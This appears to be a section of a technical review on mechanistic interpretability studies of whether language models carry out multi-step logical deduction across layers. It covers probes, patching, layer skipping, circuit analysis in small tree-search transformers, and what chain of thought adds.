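Curth and colleagues used CLUTRR, a program that generates short family stories. In one example, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. The story ends with "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and the model should continue with "grandson". The prompt gives the facts but not the rules, so the model must have learned in training that a son's son is a grandson. Every answer is a single token, so the model computes it in one forward pass.

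Proof depth differs from the number of relations. A model that works through ten relations from left to right makes nine combinations, but one that combines neighbouring pairs in parallel needs only four rounds. Some combinations are also trivial. Jim is already Kenneth's grandson after three relations, and the two brothers don't change that relationship.

Curth and colleagues tested 29 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama series, with 117 million to 14 billion parameters, on 100 stories of each length. They applied the logit lens to the last token after every layer and recorded the total probability of the 14 possible family words, whether the most probable word overall was correct, and whether the most probable family word was correct.

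In all the models, family words dominated the readout from about two thirds of the way through the layers onward. The logit lens could miss any inference a model completes before then.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy stayed low and started to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is some evidence that longer chains need more layers in larger pretrained models.

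But the total probability of family words also rose earlier for short stories in these models. The delay on long stories may therefore come from settling on the right kind of word rather than from working out the correct relation. Accuracy among the family words alone would be a better measure, but Curth and colleagues describe the delay in the other two measures. Accuracy is also lower overall on long stories, and a curve with a lower peak tends to look as if it starts later.

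Reading out only the last layer can miss correct answers that appear at earlier layers. On stories with ten relations, Phi-4-Reasoning's readout was correct up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the last layer, where the top choice was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because their prompts don't follow the format the model was trained on.

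### Following one relation through the layers

The logit lens shows only the verdict, so Curth and colleagues also traced when information about a single relation reaches the last token. They took a story about a chain of brothers and changed one "brother" in the middle to "father", which changes the right answer from "brother" to "uncle". They then ran the changed story again, but replaced one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the hidden state from the original story. This is called patching. They measured how far it restored the original answer:

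recovery = max(0, (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)),

where D is the model's output score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. A recovery of 1 means that the single replacement brought the original answer back completely.

Patching the changed word affects the model's answer in early layers, until other tokens have picked up the word's information. Patching the last token starts to affect the answer once that information has reached it. In the layers between, the model moves the information and perhaps combines it with other relations.

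In most of the pretrained models, information left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer. On average it also reached the last token at an earlier layer, whereas a model that takes one step per layer should finish later on a longer chain. Curth and colleagues conclude that models generally use more layers to integrate information when the chain is longer. But if the start and the finish both move earlier, the number of layers between them could stay the same, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In stories with more varied relations, only the start moved earlier, which fits their conclusion better.

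These traces also include wrong answers. Curth and colleagues kept every story in which the change altered the model's top answer, whether or not either answer was correct, and used about 30 per setting. So it's hard to say how much of the movement occurs during successful reasoning.

### The same models after fine-tuning

The pattern became much clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weights, and applied it only to the attention part of each layer. Both kinds of model learned to solve new stories with up to ten relations.

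In the fully fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones, the right answer became readable at later layers for longer stories. The LoRA models solved stories of all lengths at about the same layers. Patching showed that both kinds of model used more layers on longer stories, starting to mix information earlier and finishing later.

The fully fine-tuned models lost their general ability in the process. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and for the largest GPT-2 it was 14.2 before fine-tuning, 14.5 after LoRA and over 1,000 after full fine-tuning. Much like a model trained from scratch on deduction, the fully fine-tuned models no longer have to keep layers for anything else, so the clean order by layer may result from specialisation.

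They also did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, while the LoRA models kept their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to spread ten relations over all its layers has no layers left for an eleventh. But the longer stories may be easier than their length suggests, because the family trees have only three generations. Long stories therefore contain more sibling relations, which usually leave the answer unchanged, so a LoRA model could score well on them without making more inferences.

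### A queue of 16, 64 or 256 people

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used much larger problems. Their prompts describe a queue by comparing neighbours, such as "Heather is in front of Charles", with the sentences in random order. The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Another version rewords some of the comparisons, as in "Charles is behind Heather".

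They trained linear probes on Qwen3.5-9B to predict the right answer from the hidden state at the position where the model answers. At layer 26 of 32, the AUC on reworded prompts fell steeply as the queue grew. (An AUC of 0.5 is guessing.)

| People in the queue | Comparisons in the prompt | Proof depth using transitivity | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 63 | 6 | 0.75 |
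| 256 | 255 | 8 | 0.54 |

The numbers 16, 64 and 256 refer to people in the queue, not steps of deduction, so these results don't show the probe losing track after that many steps. The proof depths in the table follow from the rule that if A is in front of B and B is in front of C, then A is in front of C. Each round of forward chaining can join two stretches of the queue and double their length, so 255 comparisons take only eight rounds.

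The model may not need even those. The person at the front appears in just one comparison, and always as the one in front. Every question is about the two ends, so the model can answer it by finding that one sentence. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut and say their task doesn't isolate multi-step inference. The fall in AUC could come from the difficulty of finding one sentence among 255.

Wording also strongly affects probe results. Jiang and Zhai trained a version of the model on similar questions with reinforcement learning. For queues of 256 people, the probe on that version reached 0.90 on the original prompts but 0.65 on the reworded ones, although the queue and the number of comparisons were the same. The layer at which the answer appears also depends on wording. For queues of up to 32 people, the probe on the untuned model first reached an AUC of 0.9 at layer 16 for "in front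 of", at layer 18 when some comparisons used "behind", and at layer 13 for "left of" and "right of". A difference of a few layers between short and long chains therefore means little unless the wording is the same.

Jiang and Zhai warn that, despite the low AUC, the answer may still be present in another part of the network or in a form that only a non-linear probe can read. The sample is also small, with 30 pairs of prompts at each size. If about half the answers are "yes", the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is roughly 0.1, so 0.54 can't be distinguished from guessing, and the size of the drop between 64 and 256 people is uncertain.

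In Google's Gemma-4-31B, the right answer was still decodable with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 for queues of up to 512 people, so the loss isn't universal either. This model is larger but also comes from a different family, so its size may not explain the difference.

Jiang and Zhai also wrote Horn-clause problems with invented words, which are closer to the Fiona puzzle, but tested only the answers. When the models had to answer directly, all eight scored within four points of chance on the original wording once a problem had 32 rules. Probing those models for late steps would probably find little, because they don't seem to complete the proofs.

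### Final answers that become readable first

Liu and colleagues studied questions with two to four links from the MQuAKE dataset. Such a question might ask for the capital of the country where a book's author was born. The prompt names only the book, so the model has to recall every fact from memory. The intermediate entities are the author and the country.

They used Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. If the description names the author, the author counts as decodable at that token and layer. The table gives the average earliest layer at which the author was decodable, for questions the model answered correctly.

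| Model | Links | First intermediate entity, at the subject | First intermediate entity, at the last token | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 |

The inversion depends on which tokens one compares. At the last token, the final answer becomes readable before the first intermediate entity in both models once there are three links. But the model may have found that entity at the subject, where its name is readable much earlier. If the entity is read there instead, the final answer comes first on average only in Llama 3 with four links.

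Even that gap depends on which descriptions are included. Descriptions from early layers can be nearly random and mention common countries or cities by chance, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the questions. The gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. The counts for individual questions are more convincing. Among the questions where both entities were decodable in Llama 3, the final answer came first in 37% of those with two links, 46% of those with three and 70% of those with four.

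To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that early feed-forward layers recall many facts related to the words so far, including facts from the far end of the chain, and later attention layers select the answer. By the last token, the model has processed the whole question, so "capital" and the book's title may be enough to bring up the right city before the model has identified the author. When the recalled facts happen to appear in the order of the links, this looks like step-by-step reasoning.

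The inversion shows that later links don't always appear at later layers in a pretrained model. But early recall depends on facts from training, so the inversion is only weak evidence about a proof whose facts and rules are all in the prompt.

### Skipping the later layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether layers build on each other's results at all. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the hidden state:

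relative change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖,

where c is the later layer's normal contribution and c′ its contribution after the skip. If layer 50 needs a result from layer 45, skipping layer 45 should change c a lot.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, even though it affected the model's next-word prediction about as much. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to some point, skipping one in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens. They conclude that the second-half layers mostly adjust the probabilities of the next word, each more or less independently of the others. If so, a chain of deductions in which each step depends on the previous result would have to fit mainly in the first half.

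They then tested whether harder problems shift the work to later layers, using what they call a depth score:

d = Σ ℓ · e(ℓ) / Σ e(ℓ),

where e(ℓ) is the effect of skipping layer ℓ. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance, and should rise if longer chains rely more on late layers. It stayed flat from two links to four on MQuAKE and across the difficulty levels of a set of competition maths problems, with 20 examples at each level.

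This result is weaker evidence against layer-by-layer deduction than it seems. The score measures effects on later tokens, but a direct answer of "true" or "false" depends on the computation at the last token of the prompt. The late layers could still do useful work there. Curth and colleagues object that the score averages over all the tokens in an answer, and that levels of difficulty are only loosely related to the number of steps. The MQuAKE facts also come from memory, and Liu and colleagues found that models often don't resolve the links in order when they recall facts from memory.

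In a separate test, Csordás and colleagues looked at individual arithmetic problems instead of averaging over them. They replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an uninformative average to find the last layer at which the model still depended on that token. A model that works through a sum from left to right should depend on the later numbers through more layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers mattered equally until about the middle of the network and then stopped mattering. The models may combine the numbers in parallel, which would also fit rule composition better than one step per layer.

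### More steps or the same steps over more layers

Larger models usually have more layers. To find out what the extra layers do, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, which have 28 and 48 layers. They fitted a linear map from each layer of the small model to each layer of the large one, and measured how well it predicted the large model's hidden states. The best matches were between layers at the same relative position, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. This suggests that the large model spreads similar work over more layers. If it did the small model's work first and then did something new, the small model's last layers would match layers near the middle of the large one, and the large model's later layers would be hard to predict.

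This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. But a hidden state encodes much besides deductions, including the word's identity and its role in the sentence, so a few extra inference steps might barely change the overall prediction error. Csordás and colleagues tested only this pair of models.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to more sizes. They located the layer at which a model switches from mostly erasing parts of its hidden states to mostly strengthening what is already there. On school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models switched at these points:

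| Parameters | Layers | Switch at layer | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 | 0.69 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 0.73 |

Larger models have more layers before the switch, but these layers make up nearly the same share of the total. That share was also about the same for everyday sentence completion as for competition maths, and for models that DeepSeek had trained to write long reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that such training improves how models use written steps but doesn't increase how much they do in each forward pass. They admit that their measures are unstable. One measure, based on the logit lens, placed the switch in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at layer 20, 1 or 24, depending on the dataset.

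Extra layers can still be useful when the share is stable. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that layer count predicted benchmark performance even after they accounted for width. One explanation, from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, is that layers with similar functions probably average out each other's errors, which improves predictions without adding steps. This could also be why Zhong and colleagues' probe recovers better proof graphs from larger Qwen3 models. A larger model might make the same number of inferences but represent them with less noise, which would make them easier to decode.

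Some models do not fit this pattern. In Qwen3 32B, the early layers seem to collect information separately for each token, and the model starts combining it across tokens only at around layer 40. The transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, and Vompa and Tammet's models similarly gained from added layers on long proofs. When Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic, the change was marginal.

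Training therefore seems to matter more than the architecture's limits. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that models make better use of their layers if the layer count grows gradually during training. The effect of training is clearest in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that, when such models were trained on chains of stored facts, the longest chain they could solve grew with every loop under one training method, reaching 25 links after ten loops. These models are specialised, but they show that extra passes through the layers can let a model complete more steps when training rewards it.

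### Four reasons a step can go missing

Suppose a probe on a large model can detect "Fiona is green" but not "Fiona is red". The model may never have derived that she is red. It may have stored the conclusion at a token that the probe doesn't read, or in a form that a linear probe can't use. Or it may have answered the question by a shortcut that doesn't involve red.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that models sometimes never carry out a step. Llama 3 failed 397 four-link questions although it could answer each link separately. In the failed cases, entities from later in the chain were decodable less often. Pan and colleagues describe a related failure in which the model finds the first intermediate entity too late for the remaining layers to use it. Copying later hidden states back into earlier layers can correct the answer. The skipping experiments make both failures plausible,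 since later layers make little use of what layers in the second half of the network compute.

However, a wrong answer isn't enough to show that the model missed a step. With 16 people in the queue, Qwen3.5-9B got only about 57% of the reworded "in front of" questions right, mostly because it nearly always said yes. Yet the probe could separate the two answers almost perfectly.

Probing the wrong token can be equally misleading. In Llama 3's four-link questions, the first intermediate entity was readable at the subject from about layer 6, but at the last token only from about layer 19. A study that probed only the last token would place the step 13 or 14 layers too late, or miss it if it stopped at layer 15. Curth and colleagues' patching shows that fine-tuned models pass information through the family words in the middle of a story, so partial results may well be there too, but Jiang and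 Zhai measured the fall from 0.98 to 0.54 only at the answer position.

There's much less evidence about non-linear storage, and none of these studies compared linear and non-linear probes on short and long chains. The logit lens has a milder version of the problem, because it can read a conclusion only once it is in the output format. Curth and colleagues found that family words became readable earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, and they suspect that training determines how closely a model's hidden states align with its output layer. A model may therefore have reached a conclusion some layers before the logit lens can read it.

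Shortcuts differ from the other explanations because the model can answer correctly without the missing step. The queue questions allow a shortcut by design. Jiang and Zhai also found an accidental one in an earlier version of their prompts, which listed the names in queue order. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% on the original wording with that list and 77.3% after they shuffled it, although nobody had trained the model to use the order. For remembered facts, Pan and colleagues cite work in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers removed questions that a model could answer by directly associating the subject with the answer.

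The fall in the queue experiment could have any of four causes. The model might fail to find the decisive sentence in a long prompt, store the result at another token, encode it differently, or have relied on a cue that works only in short queues. Probing several tokens would test whether the result is stored elsewhere, and asking about two people in the middle of the queue would remove the cue. Neither change requires a new model, and the second would also let researchers vary the number of comparisons between the two people while keeping the prompt length fixed.

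## Circuit analysis and interventions

A probe can recover information from a hidden state even if the model never uses it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) gives an example from two-layer models that read a short rationale, which encodes one of eight possible situations, and then predict the matching claim. The researchers swapped in a rationale for another situation, then restored the original hidden states at the rationale's tokens. When they restored the states after the first layer, 73% to 89% of answers followed the original rationale in models trained to keep rationale and claim consistent, compared with 31% without that training. No answers followed it when they restored the states after the second layer, because no layer remained to carry information from those tokens to the answer. Whatever a probe reads from those tokens after the second layer therefore has no effect on the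 answer.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats probe results only as evidence about timing unless a successful intervention supports them. Removing attention heads, as Hou and colleagues did in GPT-2, or skipping layers, as Csordás and colleagues did, can show that a model needs a component, but not what the component contributes. Replacing a component's output with its output on a carefully chosen second input can also test what it contributes.

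### Finding a path in a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, used such replacements to trace a circuit, meaning the components that carry out a task and the connections between them. Their model has 1.2 million weights and six layers, each with one attention head. Its input lists the edges of a random 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal leaf and the root. It is trained to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

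This is deduction with one-premise rules, where the root is the fact and the goal is the query. The model writes out the path, but at a fork it must find which branch contains the goal before it writes the next node, so each search has to fit in one forward pass.

The first layer copies each parent's name onto its child's token. A linear probe on the child's token identified both the parent and the child with an F1 of 11% before this layer and 100% after it. Probing the parent's token gave an F1 of only 19%, because the parent comes first in the text and can't receive information from the child. The layer also copies the goal to the last token, where the model predicts the next node.

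The following layers contain what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends at the goal and copies the parent to the last token. The head in layer 3 finds the edge that ends at that parent, and so on, one level per layer. Six layers can therefore climb five edges. Starting from the goal is convenient in a tree because every node has only one parent, so there is only one path to follow, whereas a search from the root can branch at every node.

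They tested this account with a method called causal scrubbing. According to the account, the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal. They replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that has the same node in that position. If the head passes on nothing else, the model should do equally well. They measured

recovery = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

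where L is the prediction loss and L_random is the loss from guessing uniformly. Recovery was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. This is strong evidence about what the heads contribute, because the rest of the second tree can be completely different.

### Working backward reverses the order

The earlier chain has the fact A, the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and the query E. The table shows what each layer would add for this chain under the two methods, assuming forward chaining also uses its first layer for parsing.

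| Layer | Forward chaining | Backward search from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parses the rules | Copies E to the last token |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | C | C |
| 4 | D | B |
| 5 | E | A |

Pan and colleagues list this tree model among the evidence that transformers reason layer by layer. The model does reason this way, but its later layers reach statements of lower proof depth. Researchers who looked only for deep statements in late layers would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't reason in steps.

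Backward search also changes what the intermediate statements mean. When the search reaches D at layer 2, the model has found that D would be enough to prove E, but it hasn't yet established D. Once the search reaches the fact A, it establishes B, C and D at once. A readout for "provable" might therefore show every intermediate conclusion at the same layer, or none of them, even though the model went through each step.

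A proof-depth probe at a single layer can't show whether the model works forward from the fact or backward from the query. In a chain, the number of steps from the fact and the number of steps left to the query add up to a constant, so flipping the sign of a linear probe's weights turns a probe for one into a probe for the other.

Even the shift across layers that Zhong and colleagues report would fit both forward and backward search, because they appended each statement to the theory separately. Searching backward to a stated fact takes one step from "Fiona is green" and four from "Fiona is red", so deeper statements would need more layers whichever way the model searched. Finding the direction requires following several statements within the same forward pass.

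The tree is also the easiest case for backward search. A backward search from "Fiona is nice" reaches two premises, green and red, and the model would have to follow both. The tree model never had to follow more than one, so its circuit is weak evidence about how a model would handle rules with several premises.

### Partial paths on spare tokens

When a path in these trees has more than five edges, the model also searches backward from other nodes. It stores the results on what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, whose own content is no longer needed, such as commas. Each register's search tends to start from the same node in every tree, but it starts from another if that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared in the text yet.

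The last token then joins paths that overlap. If it already holds B→C→G, where G is the goal, and a register holds A→E→B, joining them gives A→E→B→C→G, which adds two edges in one step.

A linear probe recovered the registers' partial paths after layer 4 with an F1 of about 93%. To test whether the model used these paths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' hidden states with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

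The registers compute partial paths before the goal appears in the text, so these paths must also be present when the goal is nearby. A probe could decode them in either case, but the model depends on them only when the goal is distant.

### The one-step lookahead

The model has a cruder method for long paths, in which the heads in layers 5 and 6 raise the scores of the current node's children, except those that are leaves. A leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end. This cue works well on long paths because many side branches end immediately. A path of 10 edges, for example, uses 11 of the 16 nodes and leaves only five for side branches.

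The two heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. For most nodes inside the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. Leaves are never parents, so their scores only fall. The current node's children don't get the decrease, and those with children of their own still get the increase. Nodes already on the path get a separate penalty.

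A probe for the current node's children had an F1 of 0% after layer 4, 48% after layer 5 and 98% after layer 6. This information becomes decodable last even though finding it takes only one step, so late decodability is not a sign of a long deduction.

Brinkmann and colleagues also repeated the scrubbing but left alone what the last two heads read from the registers and from the edges' child tokens. This recovered most of the performance at all path lengths, which suggests that the account leaves out little of importance. The test can't confirm what those two heads do, because it didn't disturb those contributions.

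The analysis covered only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although training used shuffled lists. Preliminary checks suggested that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues studied a model that also has six layers with one head each, but it merges sets of reachable nodes throughout the network, so its reach can double with each layer. The search can also run backward, with each token storing the nodes that can reach it.

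Both kinds of search can start with the same copying step. In the construction by Ma and Sojoudi, the first layer copies information from each token to the next, which puts an edge's source on its target's token, as in the tree model. Later layers then merge paths, which doubles their reach. Detecting the copying step with a probe therefore doesn't show whether the model will go on to extend paths by one edge per layer or merge them.

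To test for merging, Saparov and colleagues checked whether each node on the correct path reached the last token through an unbroken series of merges. They tested 2,000 inputs, 100 at each lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps the model must search to find the goal. Almost all passed, although the model could also be using other heuristics on some inputs.

Whether a model learned to search depended on its training graphs. In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is nearly always 1 or 2. A model trained on them had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some examples. When the training graphs came from a generator that made all lookaheads equally common and removed simple cues, accuracy was nearly perfect up to a lookahead of 20.

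A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none longer. It had enough layers for longer ones, because the same architecture reached 20 when the training data included such cases. Saparov and colleagues attribute the limit to training, which did not require the model to look ahead as far as its layers allowed. Training may also explain why Vompa and Tammet's 16-layer model did poorly on proofs longer than those in its training data.

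### What happens as graphs grow

Saparov and colleagues then trained 8-layer models on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starting points for each size and 236 million examples per model. The share of models that reached 99.5% accuracy on their training data fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get past it. Models that wrote intermediate steps needed fewer layers but still struggled with larger graphs.

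In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation for failures of this kind. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which nodes are connected if no shortest path is longer than 3^L edges. Graphs within this limit push training towards the correct algorithm, while graphs beyond it push training towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. When they kept the training graphs within the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm.

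That limit probably doesn't explain the results of Saparov and colleagues. With eight layers, the limit is 6,561 edges, far more than any path in a graph with a few dozen nodes. Even if the reach only doubled with each layer, it would be enough for these models. They seem to fail because training rarely produces the method, so a missing deep inference doesn't necessarily mean that the model ran out of layers.

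### Attention heads for single inferences

The clearest circuit results in pretrained models come from written reasoning. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models as they wrote out proofs in a symbolic notation in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. They examined how the models decide which premise to use, whether to add another premise, and which rule to apply in each inference. For each decision, they built pairs of prompts that differ in a fact or rule, then copied one attention head's output from the run on the original prompt into the run on the altered prompt. The resulting increase in the probability of the original choice measures how much that head matters.

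Attention heads that process the facts and rules were concentrated in earlier layers than heads involved in the decisions. The first decision, matching a rule's conditions, occurred in the middle layers. In Llama, a single head had an effect of more than 30% on the choice of rule.

Nguyen and colleagues then switched off the most important heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the total. The share of correct inference steps fell to nearly zero in all four models. Switching off a random 3% of the heads did much less damage. On ProofWriter, which has three possible answers here, Phi-4 dropped to 29.2%, about what guessing would give. Switching off all of the important heads also reduced scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than switching off random heads did, so the important heads aren't used only for deduction.

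In this study, successive layers carry out the successive operations of a single inference. The model repeats this sequence for each step it writes, so the fifth inference uses the same layers as the first. The results show that deduction depends on particular attention heads, but they don't show that later inferences happen in later layers.

### Steering Qwen3-4B towards the correct proof

Zhong and colleagues intervened on the proof-graph information that their probes decode. They let Qwen3-4B write reasoning for ProofWriter questions, stopped it after 384 tokens, and found the latest mention of each proof statement. At layer 21, they slightly changed the hidden states of those mentions in the direction that would bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct proof graph. They then reran the text so far with this change, so that the later layers could respond to it, and let the model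 continue writing.

They tested 121 questions the model had originally answered incorrectly and 121 it had answered correctly, with three random continuations of each. In some runs, they steered again after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

| Steering after | Originally wrong, now correct (of 363) | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain | Originally right, still correct (of 363) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
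| No steering | 47 (12.9%) | – | – | 332 (91.5%) |
| 384 tokens | 63 (17.4%) | 4.4 | 34% | 331 (91.2%) |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 (19.6%) | 6.6 | 51% | 336 (92.6%) |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 (20.1%) | 7.2 | 55% | 334 (92.0%) |

The relative gains look large because so few unsteered continuations were correct. Even with three rounds of steering, about 80% of continuations of failed cases were still wrong.

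The gain is probably not just luck. Without steering, the three sets of continuations had 15, 17 and 15 correct answers, while the lowest count in any steered set was 19. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 121 questions. If we treat all 363 continuations as independent, the gain from one round is about 1.7 standard errors and the gain from three rounds is about 2.6.

### What the nudge contains

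The experiment by Zhong and colleagues supports the claim that small changes computed from the correct proof can improve the model's later reasoning. This is weaker than their conclusion that the probed structure matters for the model's behaviour.

The part of the nudge that concerns proof depth shows how the correct proof gets in. Let u be one step deeper than v in the correct proof, and let s be u's score minus v's. One gradient step on the ranking loss moves u by +c·w and v by −c·w, where w is the probe's weight vector and

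c = η / (1 + e^s),

with η the step size. If the probe has the pair in the right order with s = 2, c is 0.12η. If the order is wrong and s = −2, c is 0.88η. The nudge therefore pushes hardest where the model's current state disagrees with the correct proof. It brings in information that the model may not have worked out.

The intervention nudges only the tokens that mention statements in the correct proof, so it also marks which statements matter. This could help a model that has been deriving irrelevant conclusions, whatever the direction of the nudge.

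The paper compares steered text only with unsteered text. Neither the main results nor the method appendix reports a control with random nudges of equal size. Such a control, applied at the same tokens, would test whether the direction matters, but it might be too easy to beat. Each nudge is at most 0.1% of the size of the hidden states it changes, and a random change that small may have no effect. A stricter test would nudge the hidden states towards a wrong proof graph, using the same tokens and probes but shuffling the proof depths and arrows. If that helped as much, the correct structure couldn't explain the improvement.

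An imbalance in the answers could produce a similar table. If most of the 242 questions have the answer "true", an intervention that only made "true" more likely would correct failed cases and leave successful ones alone. Separate results for questions with true and false answers would show whether this explains the table.

Even with these controls, the experiment can't isolate proof depth, because the nudge combines the probes for proof depth, distance and adjacency with equal weight. The nudge also acts on written reasoning, so the experiment can't show that one forward pass derives deeper conclusions in later layers.

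### Testing whether the model uses proof depth

A direct test would change the decoded proof depth of one statement without changing its truth. In the Fiona puzzle, one could replace the unused fact "Fiona is kind" with "Fiona is smart". "Fiona is red" is still provable, but its proof depth drops from 4 to 1. The two versions have the same number of sentences and the same answer to the query.

One could then swap only the part of the hidden states for "Fiona is red" that lies along the probe's direction for proof depth between the two versions. Researchers should predict the effect of this swap in advance. For example, if the model uses proof depth to decide what to write next, "Fiona is red" should appear earlier in its reasoning when its decoded proof depth is 1. Swapping in the same component from another theory where the statement also has proof depth 4 should change nothing, as in causal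 scrubbing. Swaps of equal size along random directions should not produce the predicted effect either.

A model might encode proof depth without needing it for a direct answer, since forward chaining only requires tracking which statements are proven. Testing for layer-by-layer deduction therefore needs a second intervention, this time on the intermediate conclusions. One could run a version of the puzzle in which "Fiona is smart" isn't provable, take the hidden states that encode this at one layer, copy them into the same layer of the original run, and see whether the answer about "nice" changes. Repeating this at every layer would show the last layer at which the answer depends on "smart". Under forward chaining, that layer should be earliest for "young", later for "smart", and latest for "red". A backward search should produce a different order. If the model uses a shortcut that skips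 these conclusions, the answer should not change at any layer.

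## Chain of thought: writing steps out instead of computing them in one pass

A model that can write before it answers can put the conclusion "Fiona is smart" into the text and use it later like any stated fact. It has to keep that conclusion in its hidden states only if it must answer at once.

### From A to E in written steps

The earlier chain has the fact A, the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and the query E. E has proof depth 4, so to answer directly, the model must fit four inferences, or a composed rule that replaces them, into a single forward pass. The table shows what happens if the model writes down each conclusion instead.

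| Pass | Known from the text | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A, B | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | D |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | E |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | "true" |

Once D is in the text, it counts as a stated fact with proof depth 0, so deriving E takes only one rule application. Fiona's proof likewise becomes five inferences of proof depth 1. Each inference takes several passes, because "Fiona is green" is at least three tokens long.

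Writing out steps helps because a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. Within a pass, each layer can use only the outputs of the layer below, so results can't move from later layers to earlier ones. When the model writes an intermediate conclusion, the next pass takes it as input to the first layer. A 32-layer model that writes 20 tokens before a one-token answer makes 21 passes, so up to 672 layers of computation can build on one another instead of 32.

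With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state holds thousands of numbers. Seventeen bits are enough to name a conclusion, but any partial result the model doesn't write down remains available only to higher layers.

A written conclusion also comes after the whole theory, so its hidden states can reflect every fact and rule, whatever their order. In ProofWriter's step-by-step mode, which relies on the same mechanism, a program adds each conclusion to the text.

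### What written tokens add in theory

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) asked which problems a transformer can solve if it may write a given number of tokens before answering. Their transformer has a fixed number of layers, takes n tokens as input, and uses on the order of log n bits for each internal number.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
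|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, but nothing outside L |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing outside the context-sensitive languages |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory. Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise while reading the text once. The abilities in the last two rows require a slightly modified normalisation step in the transformer.

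Horn satisfiability is P-complete, so a model can't solve it with about log n written tokens unless L equals P, which few researchers expect. A polynomial number of tokens is enough. Forward chaining suggests the number can be modest, because it derives each symbol at most once and finding the next applicable rule needs no chaining. A theory with 30 symbols then needs at most 30 written conclusions.

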